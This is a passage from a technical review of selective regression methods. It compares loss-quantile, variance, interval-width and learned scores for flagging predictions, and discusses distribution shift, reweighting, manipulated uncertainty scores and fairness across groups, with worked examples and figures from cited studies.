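Every score in the main comparison ranked predictions from the same model, g, so the comparison does not show how much holding out 40% of the data for calibration worsened those predictions. Barreto and colleagues did not test a model trained on the calibration data as well.

More training data could lower the share of errors above τ without flagging any inputs. For example, if errors are normal with the same standard deviation everywhere and 30% exceed τ, making every error 10% smaller would lower that share to 25%. The table shows how much smaller the errors on three datasets would have to be to match LOCUS's large-loss rate if every input were accepted.

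| Dataset | LOCUS's large-loss rate at about 70% acceptance | Reduction in all errors needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 23.1% | 14% |
| House prices | 18.8% | 21% |
| Wave energy | 8.8% | 39% |

Doubling the training set could plausibly reduce errors by 14% on the airfoil data, where g had only about 600 training records. A 39% reduction on the wave-energy data is much less likely, because g already had 21,600 records. More data also can't remove label variance, so it would help little where that variance causes most of the error.

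Cross-validation provides held-out losses while still letting the final predictor train on most of the data, and a bootstrap variance score needs no labelled calibration data. The LOCUS guarantee still requires some held-out losses from the final predictor, but estimating the single number t takes far fewer than fitting a loss model. A fair test would give each method the same total number of labels, allow any split of those labels, and keep τ fixed in the original units.

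### Thresholds on expected loss

Vasilyev and colleagues tested expected-loss rules on eight public datasets with flagging costs λ of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, for a total of 32 settings. Their neural network with a random-forest loss model matched or beat the nearest-neighbour rejector of Li and colleagues in 30 settings and SelectiveNet in 27.

Many of these settings hardly test the ranking. Of the 30 successes against the nearest-neighbour rejector, 17 were wins and 13 were ties. In 12 of the ties, both methods had a cost equal to λ to two decimals, which is the cost of flagging every input. On these figures, flagging everything would have matched or beaten the nearest-neighbour rejector in 24 of the 32 settings, and would have matched or beaten SelectiveNet in 17.

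The cause is that λ, the penalty for a flag, was often tiny compared with the losses. On the concrete data, the neural network's mean squared error was 83.57, while λ was at most 2. Few predictions are worth accepting when the penalty for flagging is so small, so a method does well there mainly by flagging bad ones. Some loss models still accepted too many bad predictions. With a random-forest predictor and λ = 0.2 on the same data, a linear loss model had an average loss of 1.42, counting 0.2 for each flag, which is seven times the result of flagging everything. One likely reason is that a linear model can predict squared errors that are near zero or negative, and the rule then accepts those inputs.

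The wins are more informative on the building-energy and wine data, where the methods accepted enough inputs to have costs well below λ in most settings. But the compared methods used different predictors, so some of the advantage may come from better predictions. The experiments include no variance score or loss quantile. They support using a flexible model to estimate the loss, but don't show whether the user should threshold the mean loss or a quantile.

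### Interval width

In *Conformalized Selective Regression*, Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024) ranked inputs by the width of a conformal prediction interval, built with the quantile method of Romano and colleagues. They compared this score with the nearest-neighbour variance rule of Denis and colleagues and with a rule designed for fairness between groups. They tested three kinds of predictor on four datasets, at acceptance rates of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. They used 70% of the data for training and 10% for calibration.

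Interval width gave a lower mean squared error than the variance rule in 42 of 48 settings. Four of the six exceptions were with XGBoost on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, where the two rules were almost equal. On 25 other datasets, interval width did best on 20, the variance rule on three and the fairness rule on two.

Sokol and colleagues attribute the advantage to conformal prediction, which they say accounts for the model's biases. But in their formula, the conformal step widens every interval by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the inputs. The ranking comes entirely from the estimated quantiles of Y, which describe the spread of the labels and don't include the misfit of a separate predictor. The experiment therefore compares two ways of measuring label spread, and it mainly shows that quantile regression often measured it better than an average over ten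 neighbours.

Some of the gaps are also hard to explain by ranking alone. With a quantile neural network on COMPAS, the interval rule's normalized error was 0.347 at 95% acceptance and 0.343 at 80%, while the variance rule's error was 0.435 at 95%. So nearly all of the advantage was present when the rules had flagged only 5% of inputs, and flagging another 15% barely reduced the interval rule's error. A few predictions with enormous errors or a difference between the predictors could produce this pattern, although Sokol and colleagues say they held the predictors fixed.

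Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, compared a selection rule learned from the loss with selection by interval width and by ensemble disagreement. Their network predicts an interval and a value inside it, and learns two "gates", one trained on the interval's loss and the other on the value's squared error. The network accepts an input only if both gates accept it.

On 18 tabular datasets, interval width predicted large errors in the value well, with an AUROC of 0.72. It was a misleading predictor of whether the interval would miss the true outcome, with an AUROC of 0.38, because wide intervals miss less often. The learned gate beat both interval width and ensemble disagreement on all 18 datasets, and it closed a median of 87% of the gap between interval width and a ranking made in hindsight.

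These wins are on a metric that penalizes both wide intervals and missed outcomes, so they don't carry over directly to a user who only needs a single predicted value. When the interval contains the outcome, the error of a predicted value inside it can't exceed the interval's width. Rubi and Katz therefore call width an unusually strong baseline for errors in the predicted value. The intervals were also trained alongside the gates, with more weight on the inputs the gates accept, which may have made width less reliable on the inputs they reject. The advantage grew where the spread of errors varied more between inputs and disappeared on problems with almost no noise. This agrees with the theory that a score can help only if the risk differs between inputs.

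### Forecasts for unfamiliar series

The clearest failure of a variance score comes from forecasting. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* trains a model to predict the percentile of a forecast's error from features of the recent data, such as trend and seasonality. In one test, the model trained on a general collection of monthly series and then adapted to monthly tourism data using some of the earlier tourism forecasts. The table gives the average symmetric percentage error for one of the two forecasting networks, as a fraction (0.288 means 28.8%).

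| Score | 5% flagged | 20% flagged | 40% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error percentile | 0.278 | 0.249 | 0.215 |
| Variability of recent percentage errors | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.228 |
| Interval width | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.325 |
| Variance of recent residuals | 0.290 | 0.309 | 0.329 |
| Ranking in hindsight | 0.259 | 0.214 | 0.172 |

The error was 0.288 with no forecasts flagged. Flagging 40% of them by residual variance raised the error on the rest to 0.329, so the flagged forecasts were better on average than those kept. The same happened with the second forecasting network.

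A difference in units is a likely reason that residual variance sorted inputs worse than the learned score. A region with millions of visitors can have a large residual variance but a small percentage error, while a small region can have the opposite. The variability of recent percentage errors, a measure of spread in the units of the loss, did nearly as well as the learned score. On quarterly tourism data, however, the learned score was clearly better, with an error of 0.180 against 0.236 when 40% of forecasts were flagged. A user comparing scores should first put the variance score in the same units as the loss, because otherwise the learned score can do better just because the two scores measure different things.

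## What happens when inputs shift, are manipulated or come from an underserved group?

LOCUS, the batch methods and the validation certificates all assume that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration data. If the population changes, the rule can accept many more predictions with large losses than α allows. Someone who controls the inputs or the model can cause a similar failure on purpose. Even when nothing changes, flagging more inputs can raise the error for a minority group while lowering it overall.

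### A region where losses double

Suppose a calibration set contains 1,000 houses, 20 of them on the coast, and losses for all houses are exponential with a mean of $10,000. An accurate loss model gives every house a bound of about $23,000 at α = 10%. The tolerance is $25,000, so the rule accepts every house. Then a new flood map makes coastal prices harder to predict, and the mean loss for coastal houses doubles to $20,000.

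| | Inland | Coast | All houses, 2% coastal | All houses, 50% coastal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above the $23,000 bound | 10% | 32% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| Accepted with a loss above $25,000 | 8.2% | 28.7% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

A new coastal loss is now more likely than other losses to rank high among the calibration losses, so the ranking argument behind the bound fails for coastal sales. While only 2% of sales are coastal, the overall figures hardly change, so a user who checks only those figures would miss the problem. If half of all sales become coastal, the joint guarantee fails too.

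The example combines two kinds of change. *Covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs changes while the distribution of Y given x stays the same, as when more coastal houses come up for sale. *Conditional shift* means that the distribution of Y given x changes, as it does after the new flood map. Reweighting the calibration data can correct for covariate shift but not for conditional shift.

### Images from new places

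Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured such failures in neural networks that predict a number from an image. They built 12 datasets, most with a realistic or artificial difference between the training and test images. For example, one network was trained to measure skin lesions in photographs from Austria and tested on photographs from Australia. They calibrated every method's 90% prediction intervals on images from the training population.

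On the two datasets without a shift, all five standard methods had intervals that contained close to 90% of the true values. On the six real-world datasets, none of the five reached 90%:

| Task | Share of true values inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images, brain tumour size | 82% to 89% |
| Skin lesion size | 82% at best |
| Building area from aerial images | 81% at best |
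| Heart volume | 60% to 80% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue samples | 55% to 70% for most methods |

One of the five methods used a conformal interval of constant width around the prediction. This amounts to a single calibrated bound on g's absolute error, so bounds on g's loss can fail in the same way.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested whether flagging inputs could make the intervals reliable again. They flagged an image if its score was above the 95th percentile of the validation scores. Using predicted variance as the score helped only slightly. Scoring how unusual an image was, based on the density of the network's internal features, worked better.

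In one artificial dataset, the network was trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. The density score accepted 54% of the test images and raised coverage from about 54% to 89%. On the heart images, it accepted 71% but raised coverage only from about 73% to 75%. These figures imply that the intervals contained the true value for roughly 13% of the flagged cell images but 68% of the flagged heart images. The score flagged many unusual heart images, but their intervals were nearly as reliable as those of the accepted images.

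### Extrapolation in engineering data

The networks in that study were small by current standards, but newer work on tables of measurements found the same pattern. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets, using 95% intervals. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. When the test data came from conditions with little or no training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

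Methods based on decision trees failed badly outside the range of their training data, because a tree predicts a constant beyond its last split. On the building-energy data, the models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and then predicted heating loads for buildings with 40%. In one run, two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 units when the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the outcomes. The tree version of LOCUS would probably have the same problem, since the predictions of both its random forest and its BART loss model also stay constant outside that range.

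Ensembles of neural networks also gave intervals that were too narrow, with 60% coverage. But the width of those intervals had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the errors, against about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods. An ensemble's spread may therefore help a user rank unfamiliar inputs by likely error even when its intervals are too narrow.

Conditional shift is harder to notice. Lawal and colleagues followed four methods over time on a dataset where models learned to predict carbon monoxide levels from a cheap air-quality sensor, using readings from before December. On held-out readings from the same months, the four methods had coverage of 93% to 97%. From December to March, coverage fell to between 86% and 93% for conformalized quantile regression and to between 69% and 74% for a Gaussian process. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier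 range on any one feature, so a check for unusual inputs would have found little, and only new labels could reveal the change. Across methods and datasets, coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most, so a few labelled outcomes after deployment can provide an early warning.

Random splits can also hide a shift when the data contain repeated measurements. Using jet engine data, Lawal and colleagues compared calibration on whole engines with calibration on random rows, some of which came from engines the model had trained on. Calibrating on random rows lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points.

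Barreto and colleagues designed the LOCUS variant that raises bounds where data are sparse to handle unfamiliar inputs, but they tested it only on random splits, so their results don't show how it would perform under a shift. On those splits, the variant changed the ranking only slightly. At about 70% acceptance, it lowered the median large-loss rate in 16 of 26 comparisons and raised it in six, and the largest change was 1.6 percentage points. The adjustment is also limited because γ(x) never falls below 0.15, so far from the data the bound keeps rising only if the versions of the loss model disagree more.

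### Reweighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, a user can give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones. Suppose coastal losses were already twice as large as inland losses when the user collected the calibration data. The loss model is trained on only 20 coastal houses, so it doesn't capture the difference and gives every house a bound of about $23,500. If half of the new houses are coastal, about 20% of losses exceed that bound.

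The user weights each calibration house by its type's share of new houses divided by that type's share of the calibration set, which gives 50%/2% = 25 for a coastal house and 50%/98% = 0.51 for an inland one. The user then picks the bound so that the houses with losses above it carry 10% of the total weight, rather than making up 10% of the houses. This raises the bound to about $35,300, which 3% of inland losses and 17% of coastal losses exceed. The average is back to 10%, but the bound is still too low for coastal houses. For LOCUS, the user would apply the weights to the values W when choosing t.

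Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, set out what this correction requires:

- The distribution of Y given x must stay the same. After the new flood map, all the old coastal losses come from the wrong distribution, so giving them more weight leaves the bound at $23,000.
- The calibration data must include every kind of input that can occur later. No weight can make up for a missing kind.
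- The user must know the weights. If the user estimates them, the exact guarantee no longer holds, and the result depends on how good the estimates are.

Users normally have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) fixes the size of a prediction set and estimates how often the set misses the true value, much as a user might fix τ and estimate the large-loss rate. The paper shows that a better classifier can make this estimate less accurate. The estimate depends only on the share of the total weight on calibration examples that the set misses. In the paper's experiments, weights based on the conformal scores gave more accurate estimates than weights based on a network's internal features.

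Even when the weights are exact, a few houses can account for much of the total weight, which makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is about 78, so the 1,000 houses give roughly the same precision as 78 equally weighted ones.

The calculation must also include the new house's own weight, as if its loss could be infinite. Suppose there are only 100 calibration houses, two of them coastal. A new coastal house has a weight of 25 out of a total of 125, or 20%. Since this is more than α, no finite bound is valid, and the rule flags every coastal house.

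Lawal and colleagues tested reweighting under a mild shift on six datasets. It raised the average coverage of conformalized quantile regression from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%, but gave no finite interval for 26% of inputs. That share was 28% with the exact weights, so the cause was small effective sample sizes rather than poorly estimated weights. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, the method gave no finite interval for 98% of inputs, which is sensible when the calibration data contain nothing similar. But on the concrete dataset, it gave finite intervals for about 3% of inputs, and only 67% of those intervals contained the outcome.

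Laghuvarapu and colleagues offer a variant that first selects the new inputs that overlap with the calibration data, then reweights for only those inputs. They tested their methods on molecule classification, so the results may not carry over to bounds on regression losses.

### Combining a loss score with an outlier score

The scores respond differently to unfamiliar inputs:

| Situation | Loss quantile | Label variance | Ensemble disagreement | Outlier score |
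|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs that g predicts badly | High | Low if Y varies little | High if the models err in different directions | Low |
| Inputs unlike any in the data | Unreliable | Unreliable | Often high, but the models may agree and be wrong | High |
| Familiar inputs after the outcomes change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A loss quantile and an outlier score can therefore complement each other. The simplest combination flags an input if either score is too high. If the population hasn't changed, this rule keeps LOCUS's joint guarantee, because the accepted inputs are a subset of those that LOCUS would accept. But the large-loss rate among accepted inputs can rise if the outlier score mostly removes good predictions.

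Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, derive a more gradual rule. Their objective adds a penalty for accepting inputs across a wide range of possible values, whether or not the training data contain them. For a fixed predictor, the same argument gives the rule that accepts x when

expected loss < δ − λ/p(x),

where δ is the cost of a flag, λ is the size of the penalty and p(x) is the density of the data at x. Suppose δ is $20,000, λ is $2,000 and a typical house has a density of 1. The rule accepts a typical house if its expected loss is below $18,000. At a fifth of the typical density, the limit is $10,000, and at a tenth it is zero, so the rule flags the house whatever its estimated loss. Feng and colleagues note that the penalty works poorly if the realistic inputs fill only a tiny part of the permitted range, which is common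 with many features.

Adding the outlier score makes sense when new inputs may lie outside the calibration data and an unnecessary flag does little harm. A random test split contains few such inputs, so it can't show whether the score helps. A better test is to hold out a whole region or the most recent year and check whether adding the score lowers the large-loss rate there at the same acceptance rate. This test is needed because unusual inputs don't always have larger errors, as the heart images show.

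Shift can also damage the ranking of inputs. In image classification, Rabanser and Papernot found that stronger shifts moved the curve of accuracy against acceptance rate further from the ideal curve. One possible precaution is to certify one threshold on ordinary data and another on artificially shifted data, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does for decisions by language models. When an alarm detects a change, the method switches to the stricter threshold, so a false alarm can only cause extra flags.

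### Manipulated scores

Someone who can alter an input may want the rule to accept a bad prediction. For example, a seller might misreport a house's features so that the predicted price is too high and the house resembles ones that g predicts well. An attacker may also want the rule to flag good predictions, which would overload the reviewers or make them distrust the flags. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can also abuse flagging, by making the model output high uncertainty for chosen people and so denying them service, while keeping it accurate overall.

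Most of the evidence comes from classification. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) tested classifiers and image-segmentation models and found that attacks aimed only at the uncertainty estimate changed it more than attacks that also tried to cause errors. For regression, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) presents attacks that can change both the prediction and its uncertainty estimate, and reports that earlier work of this kind was rare. Rabanser also extends the owner's attack to regression.

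*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) found that its model's uncertainty rose along with its error on manipulated images. But the manipulation was designed only to increase the error, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker also tries to keep the uncertainty low. No published attack seems to target a loss-quantile score.

One defence is to assume a limit on how far an attacker can change an input and prepare for the worst case within that limit. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes this idea for prediction sets. For a bound on absolute error, the user must allow for changes in both the score and the prediction. Suppose the permitted changes can lower the score U_α(x) by at most $8,000 and move g's prediction by at most $5,000. A house with an observed score of $60,000 then has a worst-case bound of $60,000 + $8,000 + $5,000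 = $73,000, so a user with a tolerance of $70,000 flags it.

This protects against accepting bad predictions but makes the reviewers easier to flood, because more good predictions are now close to the threshold. The allowances can also be large. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) extends its guarantee to regression but calls it very conservative.

An audit is needed when a model's owner may be flagging inputs dishonestly. Rabanser combines a calibration check on reference data with a cryptographic proof that the outputs come from the model under audit. For a loss-quantile score, the auditor could count how often losses exceed their bounds in each district. Suppose 10% of losses would exceed honest bounds, but the owner has tripled the bounds in one district, where losses are exponentially distributed. Only 0.1% of losses there would exceed the tripled bounds.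 With 100 reference houses from the district, the auditor would expect about ten losses above honest bounds and would have about a 0.003% chance of finding none. The audit would miss the change if the reference data contained no houses from that district. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) also warns that a limit chosen on one dataset may fail under shift, and suggests testing several periods and subpopulations.

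### When flagging more raises a group's error

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), Shah, Bu and colleagues predicted annual medical expenses and flagged people with a high predicted variance. As they flagged more people, the error of one of their standard models fell for women but rose for men, who made up about a third of the data.

They use an artificial example to explain how this can happen. Two features, X₁ and X₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 90% of people belong to the majority. The mean outcome is X₁ + X₂ in both groups. The label variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the majority and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the minority. A variance model that doesn't use group membership mostly learns the majority's pattern, so it gives low scores to people with a low X₂. In the minority, those people have the most variable outcomes. These formulas give the following mean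 squared errors among accepted people:

| Acceptance rate | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The overall error halves between the first row and the last, but the minority's error rises by 15%, which the overall curve does not show.

Shah and colleagues prove that lowering the threshold can't raise any group's expected squared loss on accepted inputs if people with the same features have the same mean and variance of Y in every group. The predictor must also equal the conditional mean, and the score the conditional variance. The score is then the expected squared loss for every group, so a lower threshold removes the people with the largest expected losses from each group. These conditions aren't necessary. For a fixed predictor and any score, it is enough that expected loss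 rises with the score within each group.

They propose two training methods that push a network towards this condition, and neither requires a person's group label at deployment. On the medical data, one method lowered the area under the men's error curve from 0.0175 to 0.0120 and the women's from 0.0129 to 0.0087. On data about violent crime, the other method lowered the area for communities whose population was at least 20% Black from 0.0345 to 0.0296, while the overall area rose slightly, from 0.0075 to 0.0079. Both methods train a new predictor, so they don't directly help a user whose g is fixed.

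### Calibrating within groups

A user with a fixed g could instead calibrate the loss quantile separately for each group, choosing the level t from that group's held-out losses. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so a new loss stays within its bound with probability at least 1 − α for both men and women. The joint guarantee also holds for each group. This corrects bounds that were too low on average for one group.

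Calibration doesn't repair a bad ranking within a group. In the artificial example, if calibration multiplies every minority bound by the same factor, accepting the half with the lowest bounds still gives a mean squared error of 0.140. A score based on the minority's own variance would give 0.082. To get that improvement, the loss model needs group membership or other features that carry the same information, and enough losses from the minority to learn the pattern.

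Separate calibration also doesn't make g more accurate for a group or give the groups equal acceptance rates. If g predicts badly for one group, correct bounds will flag more of its members, who may then wait longer for a decision. Separate calibration requires the user to know each new person's group, which may be unavailable or illegal to use, and its corrections are noisy for small groups.

This approach could help with the coastal houses after the new flood map, but only if it is calibrated on new sales. The 20 old coastal losses predate the map, so calibrating on them would leave the bound near $23,000 on average. With enough sales from after the map, the coastal bound would approach $46,000, and a user with a tolerance of $25,000 would flag every coastal house.
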